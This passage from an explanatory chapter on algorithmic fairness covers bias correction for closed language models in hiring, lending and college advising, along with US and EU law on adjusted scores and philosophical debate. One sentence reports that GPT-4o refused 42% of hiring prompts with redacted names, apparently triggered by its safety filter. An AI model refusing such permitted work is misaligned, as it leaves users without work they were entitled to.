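The models in earlier sections perform one task and usually return a score. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from general text and answer almost any request in words. An employer can paste in a résumé and a job advert and ask whether to interview the candidate. If the answer is only "yes" or "no", the employer has no score threshold to adjust. The employer usually cannot retrain the model either, because the companies that make the best-known commercial models do not release their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

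Outsiders can still measure some kinds of unfairness. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) focuses on demographic parity because an auditor can estimate it from questions and answers alone. To check equal opportunity, the auditor would also need to know which candidates would have done well in the job.

How well a language model's outputs can be repaired depends on the task. In classification, the model chooses from a fixed list of options, such as interview or reject, lend or refuse, and keep a comment or remove it. The methods from earlier sections apply to classification once someone has obtained a score, but not directly to tasks like writing a reference or giving advice. Nearly all the evidence concerns classification, and much of it comes from hiring.

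### Recovering a score from a closed model

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and some providers disclose the highest of these probabilities. Xian and colleagues use them to build the scores that ordinary fairness methods need. One of their tasks is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by race:

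1. Describe the person in words, ask whether they earn more than $50,000, and label the possible answers A and B. Record the probability of each letter.
2. Ask for the person's race twice, once stating that their income is high and once stating that it is low. Record the probabilities again.
3. Multiply the results to get a probability for each combination of race and income: P(race, income | file) = P(income | file) × P(race | income, file).
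4. Calibrate these probabilities with logistic regression, using records of people whose race and income are known.
5. Give the calibrated probabilities to a fairness algorithm, which fits a small classifier. The language model itself stays the same.

The calibration matters because the raw probabilities change with the wording of the question and may not suit the population concerned.

A lender could use the same method without knowing an applicant's group. Suppose an applicant has a calibrated repayment probability of 0.45, and their chance of belonging to group B is 20% if they would repay and 50% if they would default. Their overall chance of belonging to group B is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 37%. With thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B, Xian and Zhao's rule for demographic parity gives this applicant a threshold of 0.43. The lender therefore approves the loan, which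 it would have refused at a threshold of 0.5.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on the closed model GPT-4o and on three models with public weights (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 3 27B). For each task, the table shows the size of the gaps in the most accurate classifier they built from a language model.

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Training examples | Gap in predictions (points) | Largest gap in error rates (points) |
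|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Sex | 2,000 | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| ACSIncome, income | Race (five groups) | 10,000 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race (two groups) | 2,000 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| BiasBios, occupation | Sex | 20,000 | 9.0 | 49.0 |

A fifth task, detecting toxic comments, used groups defined by the religions that a comment mentions.

The researchers then tightened the fairness constraint step by step and summarised the results as the area under the curve of accuracy against gap size, giving more weight to small gaps. Their baseline was the uncorrected classifier with a growing share of its decisions replaced by the most common answer, which shrinks every gap but lowers accuracy. The corrected classifiers generally did better than this baseline, for GPT-4o as well as the open models. The area is useful for ranking methods, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a lender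 would lose by limiting the gap to, say, five points.

The method is most useful when labelled examples are scarce. On the Adult data, it reduces each person to four numbers, compared with 97 in the original table and 4,096 in the internal representation of the smaller Llama model. With fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, it beat classifiers trained on the table or on the internal representations. With more examples, the table gave better results, and in the largest tests, of up to 20,000 examples, the internal representations did best. A bank with many past loans may therefore get better results by training an ordinary model.

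Leaving out the questions about group membership usually made the results worse. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the language models were poor at inferring race from those records. For the biographies, the probabilities for 28 occupations usually already revealed a person's sex, so asking about it added little.

This method requires probabilities and labelled records, and someone typing into a chat window has neither. Even OpenAI's programming interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at the time, too few for 28 occupations, so the researchers gave the missing occupations a very low value. They suggest that users without probabilities could ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. Counting is slow, since even 100 answers leave a standard error of five percentage points when the true probability is 50%. Labelled records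 are harder to get, because an employer rarely knows the race of every past applicant and never knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

A simpler correction needs no records of outcomes. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes averaging a black-box classifier's predictions over versions of a person's record that differ in the protected attribute. For example, a recruiter could score every résumé under a male and a female name. If the scores were 7.0 and 7.2, the candidate would get 7.1 under either name. This removes the effect of the name but not of anything else in the résumé that suggests the candidate's sex.

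### Do different models make different mistakes?

A customer who cannot change a model can query several models and average their answers. As with other ensembles, this removes only the errors the models do not share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors. In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% by chance.

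Buying models from different companies helped only slightly. On the four-option questions, agreement was about two percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, but more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So the most accurate models, which a customer would most want to combine, tend to make the most similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure may overstate how much error the models share, because an odd human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

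They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a good candidate whom one model underrates is less likely to get an interview through another.

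*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for "yes" on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But all three models also overestimated "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

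In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Combining 30 answers from the same model was typically only 1.7% more accurate than using one. Errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Debate made the models' answers converge without making them much more accurate.

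Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried recalibration using questions with known answers. This removed the models' overall tendency to guess too high, but not their errors on particular questions. The result suggests that a correction learned from labelled cases could remove a consistent bias against a group but leave many individual mistakes in place.

None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models to make more varied errors.

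### Do demographic biases point the same way?

Shared errors on general questions do not prove that models share social biases. If half of the models favoured men and the other half women, averaging their outputs could still cancel the difference. Hiring audits can test whether models favour the same groups. Most follow field experiments on human employers, in which researchers sent out pairs of applications that differed only in the name. These audits show whether the name changes the decision, but they do not measure equal opportunity, because a model that ignores names can still reject a larger share of one group's good candidates for other reasons.

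The largest of these audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants for the comparison by race. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to invite each applicant to a phone screen. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Advantage of White-sounding names (points) | Advantage of male names (points) |
|---|---|---|
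| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Each of the 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to three points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The average of the four later models in the table still favours both Black-sounding names and women, each by about 0.6 points.

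Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it, since GPT-5.4-mini shows no significant gap on either measure. If so, that training was the most effective repair. The audit did not test this explanation, and it includes only one model from 2023.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference for women in a Japanese setting. Five models scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10, and female names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. The effect was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

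Other tests found different directions:

- Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models résumés without names, in which languages, hobbies and volunteering hinted at ethnicity and gender in Singapore. Résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women were among the lowest ranked. On a scale where 1 means that all the models rank the groups identically, agreement was between 0.42 and 0.73.
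- *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advert for six models. Language stressing assertiveness lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates.
- *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an identical man, yet recommended lower pay for women. In some models, women were offered about 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

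*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 past job applications with names removed. Eight failed the 80 percent rule for racial groups, and the ninth just passed with a ratio of 0.81. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian applicants and 59% of Native Americans and Alaska Natives. These gaps may partly reflect differences in qualifications. The researchers also work for a hiring-software company, whose own specially trained model scored 0.96 and was more accurate. Because the language models returned numerical scores, an employer could in principle narrow such gaps by setting a different threshold for each group.

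Models are often biased in the same direction on a given task, so averaging them is unlikely to remove the bias. The direction can change with the country, the wording or the question, so a fixed correction is also risky. Adding two points to every man's score might offset a bias in one job and create one in another. The newest models in Gao and colleagues' audit date from April 2026, and none of the audits here covers models released in late 2026.

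### Adding people to the crowd

If language models are too similar to each other, people might supply the missing variety. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested this with news headlines, some genuine and some altered by swapping the social groups. For instance, a genuine headline that men felt better off than women would become one that women felt better off than men. Eighteen language models and a sample of people judged how likely each headline was to be real.

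Almost all the models assigned a higher average likelihood to genuine good news about White people than to genuine good news about African Americans. People did too, whereas most of the name-based hiring tests showed the opposite racial bias. The table gives results for crowds of eight, and the racial gap is the difference between the two averages.

| Crowd | Accuracy, plain average | Racial gap, plain average (points) | Accuracy, learned weights | Racial gap, learned weights (points) |
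|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 65.2% | 24 | 70.1% | 14 |
| People | 61.1% | 17 | 74.9% | 8 |
| Both | 64.1% | 21 | 77.7% | 5 |

With plain averaging, the mixed crowd's gap was between those of the other two crowds. Mixing different members does not cancel a bias that nearly all of them share. Most of the improvement came from learning separate weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender, so that members who judged a topic well counted for more on that topic.

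Variety made the weighting more effective. Abels and Lenaerts measured how often two members were right or wrong on the same headlines, using a statistic that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for complete overlap. The statistic averaged 0.86 between language models, 0.39 between people and 0.55 in mixed crowds. Weighting can make use of members that are right when others are wrong, but a crowd of similar models has few of them.

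The weights were learned from headlines known to be true or false. An employer would need an equally reliable record of which candidates were suitable, and weights learned from biased hiring decisions would favour the ensemble members that reproduced those decisions. The result also comes from one dataset and models from 2025 or earlier.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest approach is to instruct the model to ignore race and gender. Any user can try this, though it changes the input rather than correcting the output. Earlier studies found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests.

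Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the tests more realistic by adding details such as a company's name, location and culture. In some tests they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used four anti-bias instructions throughout. Interview rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

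The effects were hard to predict. With the Meta description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but came back in tests that added the 10% limit. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average disparity between groups, with large differences between models.

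Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but this did not meaningfully reduce the effect overall. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the prompts with redacted names, apparently because the redaction triggered its safety filter.

Deleting names from résumés leaves other clues to race and ethnicity. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a model inferred ethnicity almost perfectly from candidates' languages alone.

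### Editing the model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Differences in race or gender often correspond to a particular direction in these numbers, and the researchers removed variation along it:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that signal different groups, and average the activations for each group.
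2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length one. This is the direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. Whenever the model processes a new résumé, move its activations v to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3 along the direction, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 would both move to 2, while their components at right angles to the direction would stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and token.

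The edit usually cut the gaps to below one percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when university affiliations signalled race, although the artificial examples had signalled it in other ways. The method uses the midpoint because setting the direction to zero severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. The loss of general ability, measured by MMLU, a standard knowledge test, varied.

| Model | MMLU before editing | MMLU after editing |
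|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Editing a model's activations changes its calculation before it produces an output, so this is not output repair. It is not retraining either, because the weights stay the same and the edit can be switched off. An employer could use the method on an open model that it runs itself, but only the provider could apply it to a closed model, because it requires access to the activations. The edit was tested on four open models, in comparisons of Black with White candidates and male with female candidates. It made decisions depend less on signals of race and gender, but the tests did not show that good candidates in each group had equal chances.

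### Text without a score

Much less is known about repairing open-ended text. An employer could average the salaries that a model recommends under a male and a female name, but there is no comparable way to average two letters of reference. Letters and advice also have no agreed true positive rate. Researchers have developed many tests for stereotypes in generated text, but Xian and colleagues consider it unclear whether reducing these stereotypes makes a model's decisions fairer to groups.

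Checking a model's wording for prejudice does not reliably catch unfair decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of the explanations mentioned either, so a filter that searched the text for prejudice would have passed all of them.

A second model could also score several drafts and keep the best, which would provide a number to which a threshold can be applied. But the second model may make the same errors as the first. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' multiple-choice answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. The effect was often stronger when the grader and the graded model came from the same company.

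Good results on fixed-choice questions may not carry over to free-text answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers. The two scales differ and the study did not examine fairness, but a bias correction that works on "yes" or "no" answers would still need separate tests on written ones.

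## What stands in the way of such repairs in practice?

Buyers of ordinary prediction systems often face the same restrictions as users of closed language models. McConvey and colleagues studied such a case at a public college in Ontario, where an early-warning system helps decide which new students advisers should contact. The college bought a platform that builds models automatically. College staff could add new data but could not see most of the processing or change the algorithm the platform selected.

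The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica with the same type of model, an ensemble of decision trees. They trained it on half of the college's records, used a quarter to calibrate the scores and fit the corrections, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138 students. After training, they treated the replica as closed, so the corrections could use only its scores, the students' groups and past outcomes, and, in one case, the college's other data about each student. Nobody can check how closely the replica's predictions match the vendor's, so the exact figures may not hold for the live system.

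In this system, a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The error rates are from before any fairness correction.

| Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96.6% | 56.1% | 87.8% |
| Men | 93.1% | 40.6% | 77.0% |
| Gender unknown | 66.7% | 29.2% | 45.2% |
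| Domestic students | 92.1% | 43.8% | 75.6% |
| International students | 98.1% | 56.3% | 91.6% |

### Six corrections

McConvey and colleagues ran each correction three times, once for each of age, gender and residency. The table shows how many of the 42,138 predictions changed.

| Correction | How it works | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Sets one new threshold for everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
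| Decoupled classifiers | Refits the scores separately for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | Decides borderline cases by group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions with a high "bias score" | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets group thresholds so that half of each group is positive | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

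The bias-score method had the most misleading result. For gender, it raised the true positive rate to 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men, but it also raised the false positive rate from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. These rates imply that about 3,400 more struggling students dropped off the advisers' lists, while about 1,500 successful students rightly came off them. Accuracy fell from about 84% to 79%. Yet the gaps between men and women in true positives, false positives and positive predictions all shrank. A dashboard showing only these gaps would have shown an improvement, which McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre".

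Conformal prediction came closest to demographic parity, but it flagged about half of all students as at risk. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The true positive rate for international students fell from 98.1% to 50.0%.

GetFair and the decoupled classifiers had little effect, good or bad. GetFair's lower threshold narrowed the gap in positive predictions between domestic and international students from 16 points to 12, but raised the false positive rate for domestic students to 49.9%. The decoupled classifiers almost exactly reproduced the existing predictions.

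The reject option and bias mitigation were the two methods that favoured international students because they were the smaller group. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions for residency, all in favour of international students, and their false positive rate rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. It changed no predictions for gender.

### Failures of method and failures of access

Some of these failures were unrelated to the vendor. McConvey and colleagues reran the reject option to favour the group with the lower rate of positive predictions instead of the smaller group. This change needed no further data.

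| Gap between domestic and international students (points) | Before correction | Favouring the smaller group | Favouring the group with fewer positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 16.1 | 21.0 | 8.6 |
| True positive rate | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| False positive rate | 12.5 | 19.8 | 3.7 |

The revised version removed most of the gap in both error rates. The published rates imply that it added only about 150 errors, or 0.4 percentage points. However, advisers would have missed about 500 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer international ones. McConvey and colleagues also caution that a lower rate of positive predictions does not prove that a group is disadvantaged. Still, this output correction worked under the vendor's restrictions, which weakens their conclusion that such methods can only manage symptoms.

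The researchers' own settings caused other failures. For conformal prediction, they chose the 50% target even though the replica predicted success for about 82% of students. A target near 82% would have flagged about as many students as before. Their version of the bias-score method estimated a student's gender from the risk score alone, so a man and a woman with the same score always received the same decision. In effect, the method made a prediction of success more likely for everyone. They did not test Hardt and colleagues' standard method of setting group thresholds to equalize error rates.

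Limited access affected two methods. Bias mitigation normally tests how the model's prediction would change if the person belonged to another group. A closed system doesn't allow this test, so the researchers trained a substitute model, whose predictions may differ from the vendor's. Decoupled classifiers normally involve training a full model for each group, but the researchers had only the scores to work with. They dropped a seventh method, xOrder, because it handles only two groups and would have needed months of computation for the college's records.

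The researchers did not run the same methods with and without full access, so they could not measure how much the restrictions mattered. The vendor also did not control every upstream decision. The college chose the definition of success, which counted a student who transferred elsewhere the same as one who failed.

### Missing and guessed groups

An organisation can correct a gap only between groups it can identify. The Ontario college knew whether a student was the first in their family to attend college in only 47% of cases, so McConvey and colleagues could not test fairness on that basis. They had no data on race, ethnicity or disability. The records also combined non-binary students, students who declined to state a gender and students with missing data into one "unknown" group.

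A lender without group data might guess people's groups from their names or addresses. Suppose its guesses are right for 80% of people in each group, whatever their score or outcome. The true positive rates in the original lender example would then be as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates before correction | 64% | 16% | 48 |
| Rates the lender measures with guessed groups | 60% | 34% | 25 |
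| Actual rates after lowering the threshold for guessed members of B | 70% | 54% | 16 |

The gap appears about half its original size when measured with guessed groups, because each guessed group contains members of the other. The correction is also less precise, since a fifth of group B still faces the higher threshold and a fifth of group A benefits from the lower one. The same thresholds would have closed the gap if the group labels had been correct.

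Corrections that don't use group membership at decision time avoid some of this problem, but developers still need some people's group labels to fit and check the corrections. Țifrea and colleagues found that when such labels were scarce, their correction could do much better than the equivalent in-processing method. Part of the correction's training objective keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones, and that part can use records that have neither group labels nor outcomes.

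### How many records a group needs

Small groups make thresholds unreliable even when every label is correct. The test data contained 42 students of unknown gender, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. The replica identified 12 of the 18, a true positive rate of 66.7% with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 88%. The reject option raised the rate to 72.2%, a difference of only one student.

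To estimate a true positive rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

actual positives from the group. The table assumes a true positive rate of 70%, a base rate of 20% and a group that makes up 1% of the population.

| Margin of error (points) | Actual positives in the group | All members of the group | Records for the whole population |
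|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 323 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 2,017 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The college's 15 years of data included 154 students of unknown gender. If 43% of them succeeded, as in the test data, the college would need more than 70 years to collect data on 323 successful students of unknown gender.

The margin of error is wider for the gap between two groups' rates than for a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. With 323 actual positives in each group, the margin for the gap is about seven percentage points. Recalibration can require even more data, because it estimates a separate rate at each level of the score. Estimating the rates in ten score bands, each with a margin of five points, can require up to 3,800 people from one group.

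Developers can stabilise the estimates by borrowing data from larger groups, but this pulls the small group's correction towards the one that suits the majority. The decoupled classifiers borrowed data this way, and their predictions for students of unknown gender did not change. For groups with fewer than 20 members, the implementation predicts that everyone will fail. An ensemble like OxEnsemble can use the same records for training and for fairness checks, but it cannot add records for people who are missing from the data.

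### When the population changes

A correction can also stop working when the mix of applicants changes, even if the scores remain accurate. In the original example, the lender equalized the true positive rates at 64% by lowering group B's threshold to 0.3. If fewer of the next year's 1,000 applicants from group B have middling scores, that threshold may no longer give the group a true positive rate of 64%.

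| Risk score | Applicants, first year | Would repay, first year | Applicants, second year | Would repay, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 240 | 96 | 120 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 720 | 72 | 840 | 84 |

The scores are still calibrated, but the lender now approves only 80 of group B's 164 good payers. The true positive rate falls to 49%, which is 15 points below group A's if group A has not changed. The lender would have to find a new threshold to close the gap.

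There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. When Schweighofer and colleagues applied thresholds from one collection of photographs to another, the thresholds missed their target. In Amsterdam, the bias reversed direction after developers reweighted the training data, so corrections made before training can have this problem too. Țifrea and colleagues assume that the records with group labels come from the same population as the rest, and leave the effects of a difference to future research.

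McConvey and colleagues could not have detected this problem either, because they split the records at random, so the training and test students came from the same years. International enrolment grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and the federal government capped student visas in 2024. A correction fitted to students from before the cap might not suit those who came later.

Detecting such a failure takes time. Meta could compare versions of its models in live traffic when it introduced MCGrad, but a college has to wait years to find out who completes a programme. By then, help from advisers may have changed the outcomes. McConvey and colleagues had no records of which students had received help, so they could not tell a wrong prediction of failure from a correct one that led to successful support.

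### American law on adjusted scores

A correction that works may still be unlawful. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group. Lowering one group's threshold can reduce disparate impact but may itself count as disparate treatment.

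The U.S. *Civil Rights Act of 1991* prohibits such adjustments to employment tests used to select or refer people for jobs and promotions. Section 106 makes it unlawful to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress was responding to within-group scoring, also called race norming. Public employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Because minority applicants had substantially lower average scores, the offices converted each person's score into a percentile within their own racial or ethnic group. An office that referred everyone above the 70th percentile would refer 30% of each group. This is the same as setting group thresholds to achieve demographic parity. Before the ban, a National Academies committee had recommended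 that the offices keep using score adjustments, possibly of this kind, in referrals.

The ban does not cover every step that takes group membership into account. The Wisconsin Attorney General concluded in a 1992 opinion (*80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264*) that the state could keep its "expanded certification" procedure, which added candidates from underrepresented groups to the list sent to a hiring manager. That opinion is not a court ruling. If a résumé-scoring model counts as an employment-related test, section 106 would probably forbid an employer from setting different thresholds by race or sex. Section 106 does not apply to loans or student advising, which fall under other laws.

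Scholars disagree about whether corrections made during training are legally safer than later ones. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that they are, because a later correction openly changes people's scores according to race or sex. The legal scholar Jason Bent replied that a developer who combines racial data with a fairness constraint in training also shows an intention to treat races differently. Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, argued that even using a protected trait at decision time can sometimes be lawful, since disparate treatment depends on intent.

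Țifrea and colleagues proved that, for linear and logistic regression, a correction after training can produce the same model as a fairness penalty during training, so a sharp legal distinction between the two is hard to defend on results alone. Two employers could make identical decisions about every applicant, yet the one that corrected its scores afterwards might be easier to sue because the adjustment is visible. Removing group labels from the final step may not protect that employer, since inferring race from other facts and acting on it can also be disparate treatment.

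### European rules on sensitive data

In Europe, an organisation may need permission to use the data that a correction requires. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally made an exception for correcting bias only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit.

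The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that exception with a broader one in a new Article 4a. It now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and providers of systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore use data on ethnicity to find and correct bias in the model's outputs, but only if this is strictly necessary and the bank meets these conditions:

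- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The bank limits re-use of the data, protects people's identities and controls access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The bank records why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

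The ban on sharing prevents the bank from sending its ethnicity data to the vendor for retraining, which favours corrections that the bank can make itself. Group thresholds are harder to reconcile with the deletion rule, because the bank must know each new applicant's group for as long as it uses the thresholds. A correction that the bank fits once and then applies without group data is more compatible with the rule, although the bank may need to collect the data again if its applicants change. Article 4a does not specify whether permanent group thresholds count as correcting bias.

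The permission in Article 4a already applies, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit start only on 2 December 2027. Those duties require providers to look for and correct certain biases in their data. Article 4a itself does not require deployers to do so. It also covers only the use of data, so a bank that may lawfully process its applicants' ethnicity must still check whether discrimination law allows it to set different thresholds for different ethnic groups.

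## Does meeting a fairness criterion after the fact make the outputs fair?

A bank that can legally set different thresholds for different groups still has to decide whether it should. That depends on whether the unfairness is in the predictions or in the decisions, because a new threshold changes only the decisions.

### Keep the prediction, change the decision

The best-known argument for correcting late comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*. Take a college that wants its students to succeed and also wants to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. The argument then runs as follows:

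1. However many places the college gives to a group, it does best to fill them with the applicants in that group who are most likely to succeed.
2. The most accurate predictor is the best guide to who those applicants are.
3. A college that cares more about equity gives the disadvantaged group more places, but it still wants the likeliest to succeed.

Concern for equity therefore changes the number of places, and with it each group's threshold, but not the predictor. In the paper's words, "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator".

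The same reasoning counts against hiding race from the model. Using data on college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. This can happen when the same fact means different things in different groups. If many schools in group B offer no advanced courses, a record without them is weak evidence of a student's ability, and a model given the student's group can allow for this. The college then picks stronger students from group B without giving the group fewer places.

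The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise holds only if the model predicts the right thing. If the hospital that predicted costs instead of illness gave Black patients a lower threshold, it would enrol more of them, but not necessarily the sickest. The college must also be free to use group membership in both the prediction and the decision. American employers mostly can't use it in the decision, because the law bans adjusting test scores by race.

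A related paper, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), derives the result for a social planner who builds the algorithm herself. By contrast, a vendor that sells one score to many customers may not share the aims of whoever sets the thresholds.

On this argument, the college should use the best predictor it can get rather than keep a poor one. This may mean collecting better data before setting thresholds.

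### When the prediction itself is unjust

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model can be unjust whatever anyone later does with it. They hold that a model is unjust if its developers could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

Lazar and Stone claim that sensors, censuses and medical research tend to work better for people who are already better off, because designers treat those people as the normal case. Exam invigilation software, for example, works worse for darker skin, partly because of how cameras handle it. Such failures result from injustice and help to sustain it, so Lazar and Stone think developers have a reason to correct them that doesn't depend on any particular decision. This applies only if the underperformance is avoidable. The injustice is smaller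 if one group is harder to predict for an innocent statistical reason, and greater if the cause is past injustice or if a powerful organisation endorses the model.

The original lender example shows that equalized thresholds do not resolve this objection. If one good payer and one defaulter are picked at random from the same group, the score ranks the good payer higher 78.8% of the time in group A and 73.7% in group B, counting ties as half. Lowering group B's threshold mattered a great deal to the people who got loans, but it changed nobody's score, so the lender is no better at telling group B's good payers from its defaulters. Lazar and Stone propose testing models over a range of reasonable thresholds, and moving one threshold cannot improve the result of such a test.

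The lender could have avoided part of the shortfall by using the multicalibrated scores from the earlier example, which reflect how long people in group B had held their jobs. With those scores, the figure of 73.7% rises to 75.5%. So post-processing can partly answer the objection, provided it brings new information into the scores. Adding randomness to group A's decisions does not answer it, because group B's predictions remain as poor as before.

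Lazar and Stone conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues less than their positions suggest. Both want accurate predictions, and Lazar and Stone warn that engineers who adjust predictions to fit their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. The two sides disagree about what to do when a developer can afford to collect more records for only one group. Kleinberg and colleagues' planner would ask which records lead to better decisions, given her concern for equity. Lazar and Stone would give the disadvantaged group priority even if no decision were planned yet.

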